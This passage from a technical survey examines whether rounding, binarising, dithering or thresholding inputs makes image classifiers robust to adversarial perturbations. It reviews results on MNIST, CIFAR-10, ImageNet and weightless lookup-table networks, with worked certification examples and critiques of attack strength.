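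The reduction in computation is easier to confirm. With a binariser and ordinary training, Eykholt and colleagues reached 80% accuracy under attack in about 2.9 minutes, compared with 96 minutes for adversarial training. Combining the binariser with adversarial training gave 90% after 19 minutes instead of 273. The combined network also kept 87.13% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.35, beyond the 0.3 used in training.

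### Changes that should alter the answer

A binarised network ignores changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel on most of the image. This is desirable only if the changes leave the correct answer the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows that such changes may alter it.

Suppose an attacker adds grey strokes to a 1 so that a person reads it as a 4. If every added pixel stays below 0.5, the binariser erases the strokes, so the network receives the same image as before and outputs 1 with the same confidence. Jacobsen and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning an altered input whose true class has changed while the classifier's output has not. A certificate offers no protection here, because the unchanged output is wrong.

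To test how often small changes alter what people see, researchers took 100 MNIST test digits and searched for training images of other digits that looked similar after a slight rotation, shift, shear or change of size. They then altered each test digit to resemble its match in two ways. One version changed whole pixels, typically about 25, and undid changes that seemed unnecessary. The other changed every pixel's value towards that of the match by at most 0.3.

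Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. On the untouched digits they almost always agreed with the official label. On the altered ones, the results were as follows, with agreement meaning that at least 70% of those who saw the image gave the same answer:

| Version | Agreed on a new digit | Agreed on the original digit | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 25 pixels | 48 | 34 | 18 |
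| L∞, 0.3 per pixel | 14 | 74 | 12 |

Jacobsen and colleagues also give success rates of 55% and 21%, apparently by counting whichever answer was most common.

They then ran six networks on the images that had changed people's answers. On the L∞ images, one network got a single image right and the others got none. The six included an undefended network, so this result can't show that robustness made matters worse. On the L0 images, the undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time and ABS with a binariser 47% of the time, a difference of roughly four images out of about 55. ABS without a binariser did slightly better than the undefended network, at 58%. The study did not include the binarised convolutional network.

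Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues provided stronger evidence in a 2020 follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They raised the L∞ budget to 0.4 and also altered some digits by hand. People changed their answer on 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-altered ones. They then tested a network certified as robust at this budget on 87% of the MNIST test digits. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the hand-altered ones, about the same as guessing among ten digits. A binarised network would probably do badly on the same images, since a change of 0.4 can't flip a fully black or white pixel.

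Whether this is a fault depends partly on the use. On scanned paper, a faint grey stroke is often a smudge or ink showing through from the other side, and document software should ignore it. But a forger could use faint strokes to make a clerk and a machine read different amounts from the same cheque.

The underlying difficulty is that the same perturbation budget applies to every image. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes a person see digit x as a different digit. A classifier that is robust to changes larger than ε*(x) must misclassify that altered image, while one that is robust only up to ε*(x) may still fail on larger changes that leave the digit readable.

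*Ensemble Adversarial Training* rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees and then applied an iterated FGSM attack. Rotation alone left the error rate below 5%, but with the attack, accuracy fell to 65% for both the paper's binarised network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Flipping five random pixels as well reduced both accuracies to below 50%.

A distance measure would solve the problem if it placed every image that people read as the same digit as x closer to x than any image they read as a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had the measure could classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

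## Pixel discretisation from digits to photographs

Much of the robustness of binarised digit networks comes from MNIST, where few pixels lie near the threshold. Chen and colleagues asked whether rounding also works on other images, and whether choosing the allowed values to suit the data helps. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains colour photographs of 43 kinds of sign.

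### Two levels on five sets of images

They began with evenly spaced levels, as in feature squeezing. With eight levels, for example, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 5/7, or about 0.71. The white-box, adaptive attack used BPDA, with their weighted average of the levels as the smooth substitute for rounding.

These results are for two levels and networks with ordinary training. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then the accuracy under attack.

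| Images | L∞ budget | No binariser | Binariser added | Retrained on binarised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.17% / 0.00% | 98.76% / 75.39% | 99.09% / 80.91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 91.18% / 0.00% | 77.18% / 38.07% | 86.44% / 41.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 95.01% / 4.20% | 38.30% / 18.05% | 80.38% / 46.44% |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 97.35% / 7.83% | 61.91% / 32.12% | 68.70% / 29.60% |
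| ImageNet | 1/255 | 94.50% / 27.50% | 50.80% / 24.40% | not tested |

MNIST is far ahead even though its budget is three times that of Fashion-MNIST and 38 times that of CIFAR-10. With equal budgets, the gap would be wider. The ImageNet figures also overstate robustness, because the attack took only one step. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, ran a ten-step attack at the same budget against an undefended network of the same design, and its accuracy fell to 16.0%.

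Chen and colleagues conclude that reducing the colour depth doesn't substantially improve robustness on photographs. The retrained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack did rise from 4% to 46%, but its clean accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and the perturbation budget was tiny. In *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples*, Lo and Patel (2021) trained a different CIFAR-10 network on one-bit images. Its accuracy was only 15.26% under an attack with a budget of 8/255.

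Using more levels restores clean accuracy but loses the robustness, as the table shows for CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 2/255. The second column is the share of the range from 0 to 1 that lies within 2/255 of a threshold, where an attacker can change the rounded value.

| Levels per channel | Range near a threshold | Ordinary network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 38.30% / 18.05% | 80.38% / 46.44% |
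| 8 | 11% | 83.66% / 9.12% | 92.27% / 28.13% |
| 16 | 24% | 92.71% / 6.72% | 94.22% / 13.84% |
| 32 | 49% | 94.40% / 4.51% | 94.81% / 6.10% |

Binarising often harms adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, two levels reduced accuracy under attack from 45.50% to 34.30%, while 32 levels raised it slightly to 47.20%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from 71.53% to 66.52%. These networks already resist small changes, so they gain little from rounding those changes away and still lose image detail.

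There were two exceptions. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack rose from 5.20% to 11.90%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.40% to 56.20%. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 92.72% to 97.32%. This gain is suspicious because retraining with the binariser in place brought accuracy under attack back down to 92.89%. The base classifier was the network of Mądry and colleagues, whose first layer hides the gradient at black pixels, so the 97.32% may partly reflect a masked gradient.

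### Fitting the allowed values to the data

Evenly spaced levels can be a bad choice for a particular set of images. Chen and colleagues give the example of single-pixel images whose value is near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns every image white, whereas rounding to 0.6 or 1 would keep the classes apart. The researchers tried two ways of finding better levels.

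Density estimation picks the most common pixel value in the training images, deletes every pixel within a distance r of it to keep the chosen values apart, and repeats until it has k values. Suppose the training pixels are 50 at 0, 20 at 0.05, 12 at 0.6 and 18 at 1, with r = 0.3 and k = 2. The method picks 0 first, deletes the pixels at 0 and 0.05, and then picks 1, the most common value left.

The other method, k-medoids, starts with k pixel values picked at random from the data. It swaps one of them for another pixel value whenever the swap reduces the total distance between the pixels and their nearest chosen values. This loses as little detail as possible but doesn't guarantee any separation between the chosen values.

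In colour images, each allowed value is a whole colour, so a fair comparison has to count colours. Two levels in each of three channels make 8 colours, and 16 levels make 4,096. For the CIFAR-10 network without retraining, the results were:

| Allowed colours | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8, evenly spaced | 38.30% | 18.05% |
| 10, density estimation | 42.70% | 16.40% |
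| 4,096, evenly spaced | 92.71% | 6.72% |
| 300, density estimation | 91.30% | 7.60% |
| 300, k-medoids | 92.73% | 8.56% |

A fitted palette of 300 colours preserves as much accuracy as 4,096 evenly spaced ones, but fitting barely changes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Fitting made no difference on MNIST because black and white were already good choices. The one clear gain was on Fashion-MNIST, where k-medoids raised clean accuracy from 77.18% to 82.45% and accuracy under attack from 38.07% to 48.44%.

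In CIFAR-10, there is no safe place to put the boundaries between colours. The training images contain about four million distinct colours, and when Chen and colleagues plotted a sample of them, no separate clusters appeared. The colours were densest along the line from black through grey to white, and density estimation picked its colours from there. Those colours represent strong reds and blues poorly, and the boundaries between them run through dense regions, where an attacker can push many pixels across.

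*Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs* (2020) tries to create the missing gaps by training filters whose outputs fall into well-separated clusters, then rounding those outputs instead of the pixels. It proves that perfect separation would eliminate the perturbation, but its experiments cover only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Zhang and Liang had more success with photographs by fitting the colours to each image separately and adding random noise. Their method picks five colours from a sample of the image's own pixels, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, and replaces each noisy pixel with the nearest of the five. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they attacked a smooth version of the defence with ten steps of PGD, averaging 100 noisy gradients at each step:

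| L∞ budget | No defence | Four levels per channel | Noise alone | Noise and five fitted colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 16.0% | 20.4% | 57.3% | 56.0% |
| 2/255 | 6.0% | 8.7% | 29.9% | 46.0% |
| 4/255 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 11.4% | 29.4% |

The noise is essential, since accuracy under attack was very low without it. With a threshold of 0.5 and no noise, moving a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55 always turns it from black to white. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, the same move only raises the chance of white from 37% to 63%, so the attacker has less control over the rounded image. For the smooth version, replacing the fitted colours with eight fixed ones lowered accuracy at the largest budget from 30.5% to 15.9%.

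This partly contradicts the poor results from fixed palettes, although a ten-step attack is short and all the figures are upper bounds. Zhang and Liang could certify ImageNet images only against changes smaller than a tenth of one grey level.

### When rounding provably works

Chen and colleagues also describe idealised images for which rounding must succeed. Each pixel of such an image starts as one of k true values, any two of which are at least Γ apart. Random noise then moves the pixel by at most Γ/8, with larger movements less likely. If the training set is large enough, density estimation will very probably find every true value to within some small error ν. (With unlimited data, their formula gives ν = σ√(ln k), where σ measures the spread of the noise.)

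Their theorem requires Γ > 16ν and covers every budget ε up to 5ν. Under these conditions, an attacker can't change the value to which any pixel rounds. They leave out the last step of the proof, but it needs only the triangle inequality:

1. Noise and attack together move a pixel at most Γ/8 + ε from its true value. The fitted version of that value is therefore at most Γ/8 + ε + ν away.
2. Every other true value is at least Γ from the pixel's own, so every other fitted value is at least 7Γ/8 − ε − ν away from the pixel.
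3. The right fitted value is the nearest if the first distance is smaller than the second, which simplifies to ε < 3Γ/8 − ν.
4. If Γ > 16ν, the right-hand side is more than 6ν − ν = 5ν, so every budget up to 5ν is safe.

The inequality in the third line is more informative than the theorem. It gives the true limit, 3Γ/8 − ν, which shrinks as the fit gets worse. The theorem's limit of 5ν grows with ν, so it seems to reward a poor fit. For black and white pixels (Γ = 1) with fitted values off by 0.05, the theorem guarantees safety up to 0.25, and the inequality guarantees it for any budget below 0.325.

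The base classifier F must still correctly classify an image without the noise or the perturbation, but with each true value replaced by a fitted one up to ν away. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a fivefold boost, since a classifier that tolerates colour shifts of ν becomes robust to attacks of 5ν. Tolerating these shifts is easier than resisting an attack of size ν, because all pixels with the same true value shift by the same amount and the attacker doesn't choose the shift.

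The theorem assumes that every pixel starts within 0.125 of black or white, on a scale where the two are 1 apart, but about 6% of the pixels in an average MNIST digit lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The theorem explains why MNIST is easy, but a guarantee for an actual digit requires a separate calculation.

### Certifying an image by checking every outcome

A pixel that can flip doesn't rule out a certificate, so long as the classifier gives the right answer both ways. Chen and colleagues first list the values to which each pixel could round. An attack can take a pixel at most ε further from its nearest allowed value and at most ε closer to another one, so the list needs to contain only the allowed values c that satisfy

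|x − c| < |x − c*| + 2ε

where c* is the nearest. They then run the base classifier on every combination of listed values. If it is right each time, no attack within the budget can succeed.

An example image has three pixels, a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and c = 0.6. The classifier's score is −3a + 2b + 2c, and a positive score means class A, the correct class. Discretisation maps each pixel to 0 or 1, and the perturbation budget is 0.2.

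- Pixel a is 0.1 from black and 0.9 from white. Since 0.1 + 0.4 is less than 0.9, it can only round to black.
- Pixel b is 0.1 from white and 0.9 from black, so it can only round to white.
- Pixel c is 0.4 from white and 0.6 from black. Since 0.4 + 0.4 is more than 0.6, it can round to either.

This leaves two possible images, (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), with scores of 4 and 2. Both scores give A, so the image has a certificate even though an attacker can flip one of its three pixels.

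With a budget of 0.45, every pixel can become either 0 or 1, and one of the eight combinations, (1, 0, 0), scores −3. The certificate fails, and the attacker can produce this combination by submitting (0.55, 0.45, 0.15). With a single threshold, the combinations are exactly those an L∞ attacker can reach, so any misclassified combination gives a working attack. With several levels or with colours, the lists may include values the attacker can't reach, so a failed certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists.

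The number of combinations doubles with every pixel that can flip. Chen and colleagues gave up on images with more than about 30 such pixels at small budgets, and 25 at larger ones. These are their results for the 10,000 MNIST test digits:

| Budget | Most flippable pixels checked | Certified | Wrong for some combination | Too many to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
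| 0.10 | 30 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 26 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 25 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 25 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At 0.10, this simple method beat the best certified figure that Chen and colleagues knew of, which was 94.18%. (Zhang and Liang soon afterwards cited 97.7% for a network trained with certification in mind.)

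The fall from 96.43% to 4.31% is mostly due to the amount of computation enumeration requires. Any digit that fails at 0.10 must also fail at every larger budget, so the true share of failures can't drop from 2.27% to 0.02%. The missing failures have moved into the last column. Part of the sudden fall at 0.15 comes from lowering the limit from 30 pixels to 26.

At a perturbation size of 0.30, the certificates prove a robust accuracy of at least 4.31%. Under the BPDA attack, an adversarially trained network with two fitted values, apparently the same network that was certified, kept an accuracy of 97.24%. Its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between these two figures.

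A search can avoid checking the combinations one by one. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) turned the question into a logic problem and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. When some of the solver's choices lead to a contradiction, it records which choices caused it and never tries that combination again, whatever the values of the other pixels. This can rule out vast numbers of outcomes at once. The method requires a network whose internal signals are 0 or 1 and whose weights are restricted to −1, 0 and 1.

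With a budget of 0.3, Jia and Rinard's larger MNIST network was 96.36% accurate on clean digits and 87.90% accurate under PGD. Its exact robust accuracy was 77.59%, which the solver computed in about 0.004 seconds per digit. A smaller network was 80.70% accurate under PGD, but its exact robust accuracy was 66.42%. PGD therefore overstated robust accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points, even though Jia and Rinard had tuned its gradients for these networks. Robust accuracy measured with attacks on other binarised networks could be too high by a similar amount.

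Rounding can do better on MNIST than these exact figures show. Jia and Rinard rounded in steps of 2ε, which puts the thresholds at 0.3 and 0.9 when ε is 0.3. An attacker can therefore change the level of any white pixel by lowering it from 1 to 0.7. A single threshold at 0.5 would have prevented that.

### Counting what an attacker can reach

Chen and colleagues use the same lists to compare datasets. Multiplying together the number of values each pixel can reach gives the number of different rounded images an attacker can produce. In the median MNIST digit, 47 of the 784 pixels can flip, which makes 2⁴⁷, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, possible images. (The paper gives the product as approximately 47, but that is its base-2 logarithm.) For the median CIFAR-10 photograph and a palette of 300 colours, the number is about 300²⁷⁶, which has 684 digits and corresponds to between four and five reachable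 colours for a typical pixel.

These counts are exact for a single threshold and upper bounds otherwise. The argument that a large count leads to a successful attack is heuristic. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with one-pixel images, where the range from 0 to 1 is divided into many short intervals that alternate between two classes. With ten intervals, binarising at 0.5 puts both classes into each half, so no classifier can be right more than 60% of the time. Allowing ten values, one per interval, would permit perfect accuracy, but an attacker with a budget slightly above 0.05 could then move nine images in ten into a neighbouring interval with the wrong class.

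They suggest that real photographs behave similarly. An ordinary network has small pockets of wrong answers all around an image, and a defender who wants to keep accuracy high has to round finely. The attacker can then reach many different rounded images, at least one of which will probably fall in one of these pockets. This argument is plausible and fits the experiments, but it is not a proof. One step is also loose, because it finds a nearby image that the ordinary network gets wrong, whereas the defended system classifies the rounded version, which the network might get right.

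The number of images an attacker can reach is, by itself, a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. If the channel values in CIFAR-10 are spread fairly evenly, an attacker with a budget of 2/255 can flip about 48 of the 3,072 values in a binarised photograph, almost the same number as in an MNIST digit at 0.3. Yet the retrained CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under attack and the retrained MNIST network 81%. Without any rounding, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can produce up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of a photograph, but an adversarially trained network still kept 45.50% accuracy. How the base classifier responds to the reachable images matters at least as much as how many there are. Chen and colleagues allow for this by limiting their conclusion to base classifiers that have little robustness of their own.

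### Halftoning

Thresholding a photograph turns a light grey sky white and a dark grey road black. Newspapers reproduce shades of grey with only black ink by varying the density of the dots, a technique called halftoning. A halftoned image is binary but keeps the original shades when averaged over small areas, so it seems to offer the benefits of one-bit rounding while losing less detail.

The usual method is Floyd–Steinberg dithering. It goes through the pixels from left to right and top to bottom, rounds each to black or white, and passes the rounding error to neighbours it hasn't yet reached. The pixel to the right gets 7/16 of the error, and the three pixels below get 3/16, 5/16 and 1/16.

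For example, suppose a single row has five pixels, all with the value 0.4, and each passes its whole rounding error to the right. The first rounds to 0 and passes on 0.4. The second now counts as 0.8, so it rounds to 1 and passes on −0.2. The full row becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is two-fifths white. Thresholding would have made the whole row black.

But when errors are passed on, a pixel's distance from 0.5 no longer certifies that it is safe, as it does with plain thresholding. Suppose an attacker lowers the fourth pixel from 0.4 to 0.29. With a plain threshold at 0.5 this has no effect, because both values round to black. In the dithered row, the error passed to the fourth pixel had raised it to 0.6, which rounds to white. The same error now raises it only to 0.49, which rounds to black. The error from that rounding makes the fifth pixel white, and the row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. A change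 in one pixel can therefore change the output at other pixels.

Huang, Liao and Huang, in *Defense Mechanism Against Adversarial Attacks Using Density-based Representation of Images*, tested halftoning against fixed attacks on small greyscale photographs. PGD cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 62.0% to 10.1%. A network trained on halftones was 61.1% accurate on clean images and 57.23% on attacked ones. The ordinary network was only 12.0% accurate on halftones converted back to grey, even when the images were clean, and they concluded that the defence works only with retraining.

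They also attacked the halftones directly and noted that the damage was easy to see, as expected when every altered dot flips between black and white. This attack doesn't test the defence against someone who alters the grey photograph and lets the dithering rearrange the dots.

Lo and Patel did test this attacker, using BPDA with the identity as the substitute. Their results for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, again give clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack:

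| Transformation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03% / 0.01% | 83.31% / 51.15% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.17% / 0.20% | 75.96% / 44.59% |
| One-bit rounding | 78.87% / 15.26% | 71.66% / 47.34% |
| Halftoning | 88.57% / 9.53% | 84.37% / 60.01% |

With ordinary training, halftoning gives almost ten percentage points higher clean accuracy than one-bit rounding, but it is less robust. With adversarial training, it appears to add nearly nine points of robustness without reducing clean accuracy.

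That gain needs a stronger test. The attack took only five steps in both training and testing, and Lo and Patel argue that passing on the errors makes it hard for BPDA to approximate the gradient. If so, the defence masks the gradient, and a better attack may lower the 60%. The accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30% and then to about 8% as attacks improved.

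Dithering can also use more than two levels. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) dithers the inputs to DINOv2, a large vision network that developers reuse for many tasks without retraining. Two levels per channel reduced its accuracy on clean photographs from 94.89% to 27.52%, because the network had never been trained on dot patterns. With three levels, clean accuracy was 91.74% with dithering and 85.85% with plain rounding. Under the strongest fixed attack, with a budget of 3/255, these accuracies fell to 75.23% and 65.66%. Blurring the images after dithering raised accuracy under this attack from 75.23% to 79.55%.

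Belousov and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, which lowered accuracy only from 79.55% to 77.33%. The attack rounds the image during the search and uses the straight-through estimator for the gradient. In half of its settings, it rounds at every step, which made it much weaker than the fixed attack. Without the defence, the network's accuracy was 0.39% under the fixed attack and 91.61% under the adaptive one. Since the adaptive attack hardly fools even an undefended network, the 77.33% is not evidence that the defence works.

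The other settings round only half the time and work better, but their description includes no blurring. A network protected by blur alone kept 67.37% accuracy under this attack. Because a blur is smooth, an attacker can follow the gradient through it. When Lo and Patel did so on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0.20%. They used a larger budget and a different network, but the contrast suggests that much of the 77.33% comes from a blur that the attack left out.

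## Weightless networks, which must binarise their inputs

A weightless neural network can't work without rounding its inputs, a step that was optional in most of the systems described so far. It replaces the arithmetic of an ordinary network with lookup tables, and a table needs an exact address made of zeros and ones. *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (Susskind, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called BTHOWeN, designed for small, low-power devices. On MNIST, the medium-sized BTHOWeN model was 94.3% accurate, against 94.6% for a small ordinary network, and used 16% as much energy.

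Coutinho and colleagues tested how well such networks resist both random noise and perturbations aimed at their thresholds.

### Classifying by lookup

The best-known weightless network is WiSARD, which dates from 1981 and went on sale in 1984. It first turns the input into a row of bits, most simply by comparing each value with one threshold, often the mean of that value in the training data. Thermometer encoding gives several bits per value, and *nanoML for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) points out that a sensor could produce this code directly.

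WiSARD then splits the bits into fixed, randomly chosen groups called tuples. Each class has one table per tuple, with an entry for every pattern the tuple can take, and all entries start at 0. Training on an example sets the entries for its patterns to 1 in the tables of the correct class. To classify a new input, WiSARD looks up the input's patterns in each class's tables and counts the 1s for that class. This count is the class's response, and WiSARD picks the class with the highest response.

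Suppose a six-bit input is split into three tuples of two bits. Training uses two examples of class A, 11 10 00 and 11 00 01, and one of class B, 00 10 11. The new input 11 10 01 differs from all three, but each of its patterns occurs in the same position in an example of A, so A's response is 3. Only the middle pattern occurs in the same position in the example of B, so B's response is 1 and the answer is A. A single table for all six bits would not have recognised the input, and for a binarised MNIST digit such a table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ entries.

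The main model that Coutinho and colleagues tested has 50 tables per class, each reading 48 bits, and stores only the patterns that occur in training. Another model, Bloom WiSARD, replaces each table with a Bloom filter, a compact memory that matches every stored pattern but occasionally also matches one that it never stored.

### Counting the thresholds within reach

Coutinho and colleagues call their count of the thresholds within reach the threshold exposure of an input. If xⱼ is the j-th value and τⱼₖ is its k-th threshold, the exposure is the number of pairs (j, k) for which

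|xⱼ − τⱼₖ| ≤ ε

In their example, an input has two values, 0.34 and 0.74, and each is compared with thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, giving the codes 1000 and 1110. With ε = 0.07, an attacker can move the first value between 0.27 and 0.41, which includes only the threshold 0.4, and the second between 0.67 and 0.81, which includes only 0.8. The exposure is 2, so at most two of the eight bits can change.

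An exposure of zero certifies the prediction, because no bit can change. If some bits can change, the winning class's lead may still be large enough to certify it. Let q be the number of tuples that contain at least one exposed bit. Each of these tuples can lower the winner's response by at most 1 and raise a rival's by at most 1, so the lead can shrink by at most 2q. If the lead is greater than 2q, no change within the budget can alter the prediction.

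In the six-bit example, A leads by 2. An attacker who can flip both bits of the first tuple can change it from 11 to 00, which lowers A's response to 2 and raises B's to 2, so a lead of exactly 2q guarantees only a tie. If the attacker can flip only the first bit, the tuple becomes 01, which occurs in no training example, and A still wins by 2 to 1. The certificate doesn't cover this second case, although the answer is safe, because it assumes that every exposed tuple does as much damage as possible.

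Coutinho and colleagues establish the certificate only for exact tables and leave Bloom filters to future work. The same argument seems to cover Bloom filters, because each filter still adds either 0 or 1 to a response.

A bigger problem is that the certificate is probably useless for the paper's main model at realistic budgets. The paper doesn't report how many digits the certificate covers, so what follows is a rough estimate. With one bit per pixel and ε = 0.15, about 2.9% of MNIST pixels can flip, or 23 per digit. A tuple of 48 randomly chosen bits then has about a 76% chance of containing at least one pixel that can flip, so about 38 of the 50 tuples are exposed. The winning class would need a lead of more than 76, twice the number of exposed tuples, but its lead can't exceed 50.

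An exact check would take little computation in a simpler design, with one bit per value and each bit in only one tuple. For each rival class, the check would try every pattern that each tuple can reach, find the worst, and add up these worst cases over all tuples. The work would depend on the number of exposed bits in each tuple rather than in the whole image, which avoids the explosion that stopped Chen and colleagues from certifying digits at larger budgets.

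Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, check a related design exactly. Their networks consist of logic gates and take thermometer codes as input, so a SAT solver can search for two similar inputs that get different answers. If no such pair exists above some level of confidence, the network is guaranteed to be robust for every input at that level, tested or not. The networks were small, with three layers of at most 300 gates, and the data were records, such as credit applications, with at most 16 features.

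### Random noise and a deliberate search

Coutinho and colleagues first added random noise to MNIST digits. One kind moved every pixel up or down by 0.1, and the other was Gaussian with an L2 norm of 3. The main model's accuracy fell from 94.80% to 94.71% with the first and to 93.84% with the second. Bloom WiSARD also kept over 98% of its accuracy.

An L2 length of 3 sounds large, but spread over 784 pixels it is only about 0.107 per pixel, and most pixels don't reach a threshold. An attacker can spend the same budget on fewer pixels. Coutinho and colleagues did this with simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a step in the wrong direction so that it doesn't get stuck. It works as follows:

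1. The attacker picks a random pixel and moves it just across one of the two nearest thresholds. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel at 0.34 moves to 0.4 or to just below 0.2.
2. If the move would exceed the L2 budget, the attacker draws another.
3. The attacker queries the system and computes E, the correct class's lead divided by the sum of all responses. If E is negative, the attack has succeeded.
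4. If the move lowered E, the attacker keeps it. If it raised E by some amount d, the attacker keeps it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls with every step.

The attack took up to 5,000 steps for each of 200 test digits. Clean accuracy was between 94.5% and 95.0% at every number of bits, but the attack's success rate varied widely:

| Bits per pixel | Success rate | Success on digits classified correctly before the attack | Solid pixels the budget can push across a threshold |
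|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 60.2% | 36 |
| 2 | 75.5% | 74.9% | 81 |
| 4 | 90.0% | 89.6% | 225 |
| 6 | 95.0% | 94.8% | 441 |

The last column follows from the spacing of the thresholds. With b evenly spaced thresholds, a fully black or white pixel is 1/(b + 1) from the nearest one. Moving it there adds 1/(b + 1)² to the squared size of the perturbation, which is limited to 9, so the attacker can make up to 9(b + 1)² such moves. Extra bits barely improved accuracy on clean digits, but they let the attacker cross many more thresholds.

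This budget is very large, twice the 1.5 that already reduced Schott and colleagues' binarised convolutional network to 3% accuracy. At a budget of 3, Qian and Wegman (*L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, 2018) measured accuracies of 0% for an ordinary MNIST network, 7.6% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and 24.4% for the best of their own.

One-bit WiSARD appears to beat all of these, with 38% of digits surviving, but it faced a much weaker attack. Qian and Wegman allowed up to a million iterations, which mattered a lot because the network of Mądry and colleagues still had 51.5% accuracy after 1,000.

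The annealing settings also suggest that the attack searches poorly. The temperature starts at 10 and falls by 0.1% per step, while E lies between −1 and 1. At the start, even a step that raises E by 2, the largest possible increase, has an 82% chance of acceptance. With one bit per pixel, about 36 moves of solid pixels use up the budget. The temperature is then still above 9.6, so the attacker has chosen those pixels almost at random. Moving them back across the threshold later doesn't restore the budget. Even after 5,000 steps, the temperature is about 0.067, and a step that raises E by 0.02 has a 74% chance of acceptance.

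A greedy search like that of Balkanski and colleagues would probably do better, as would a white-box attacker who could read from the tables which patterns favour a rival class. The attack has the most room for improvement at one bit, so a stronger one might narrow the gap between 62% and 95%.

Coutinho and colleagues also tried transfer attacks. They trained an ordinary network to reproduce WiSARD's outputs, then attacked it with an L∞ budget of 0.15. The attacks included MI-FGSM, a version of the basic iterative method that carries over part of each step's direction to the next. All of them fooled the substitute on 89 to 95% of the digits that WiSARD had classified correctly. The last four columns show how many of the successful images also fooled WiSARD:

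| Bits per pixel | Pixels whose code can change | FGSM | Basic iterative method | MI-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 3.87% | 8.69% | 7.43% | 4.18% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 7.09% | 13.57% | 15.00% | 8.22% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 21.15% | 30.99% | 25.45% | 17.12% |
| 6 | 100% | 23.61% | 35.66% | 39.68% | 30.80% |

The jump to 100% occurs because the lowest of six thresholds is at 1/7, about 0.143. A budget of 0.15 is just enough to push a black pixel across it, and 81% of the pixels in the test digits are completely black. Exposure limits what an attacker can change, but it is a poor guide to the damage those changes do. FGSM's transfer rate tripled between two bits and four, then rose by less than three percentage points at this jump.

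### Thresholds that crowd around common values

The position of the thresholds can matter more than their number. Susskind and colleagues argue that evenly spaced thresholds waste bits on rare values. BTHOWeN instead treats each pixel's values in the training data as normally distributed, and places the thresholds so that a value is equally likely to fall in each interval, which puts them closer together near the mean. On MNIST, this reduced the average error by 12.9% compared with even spacing.

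It also makes the code very sensitive. Coutinho and colleagues give the example of a feature with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, whose four thresholds are about 0.758, 0.787, 0.813 and 0.842. A value of 0.75 becomes 0000 and 0.85 becomes 1111, so a change of 0.1 flips every bit.

With crowded thresholds, BTHOWeN's accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.20% to 10.12%, about the same as guessing, under random noise of 0.1 per pixel. It fell to 13.14% under Gaussian noise with an L2 length of 3. Neither change was adversarial. When Coutinho and colleagues gave the same model evenly spaced thresholds, its accuracy was 94.16% on clean images, 94.33% with the 0.1 noise and 91.88% with the Gaussian noise. The 0.1 noise changed an average of 613 of a digit's 4,704 bits with the crowded thresholds and 52 with the evenly spaced ones.

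MNIST suits the crowded thresholds badly because so many of its pixels are nearly always black. Take a pixel with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its six thresholds run from −0.043 to 0.063, and four of them lie between 0 and 0.1. Raising this pixel from 0 to 0.1 changes its code from 110000 to 111111. Six evenly spaced thresholds start at 0.143, so the same change does nothing. (The even spacing is a little lucky here, since noise of 0.15 would have reached the first threshold.)

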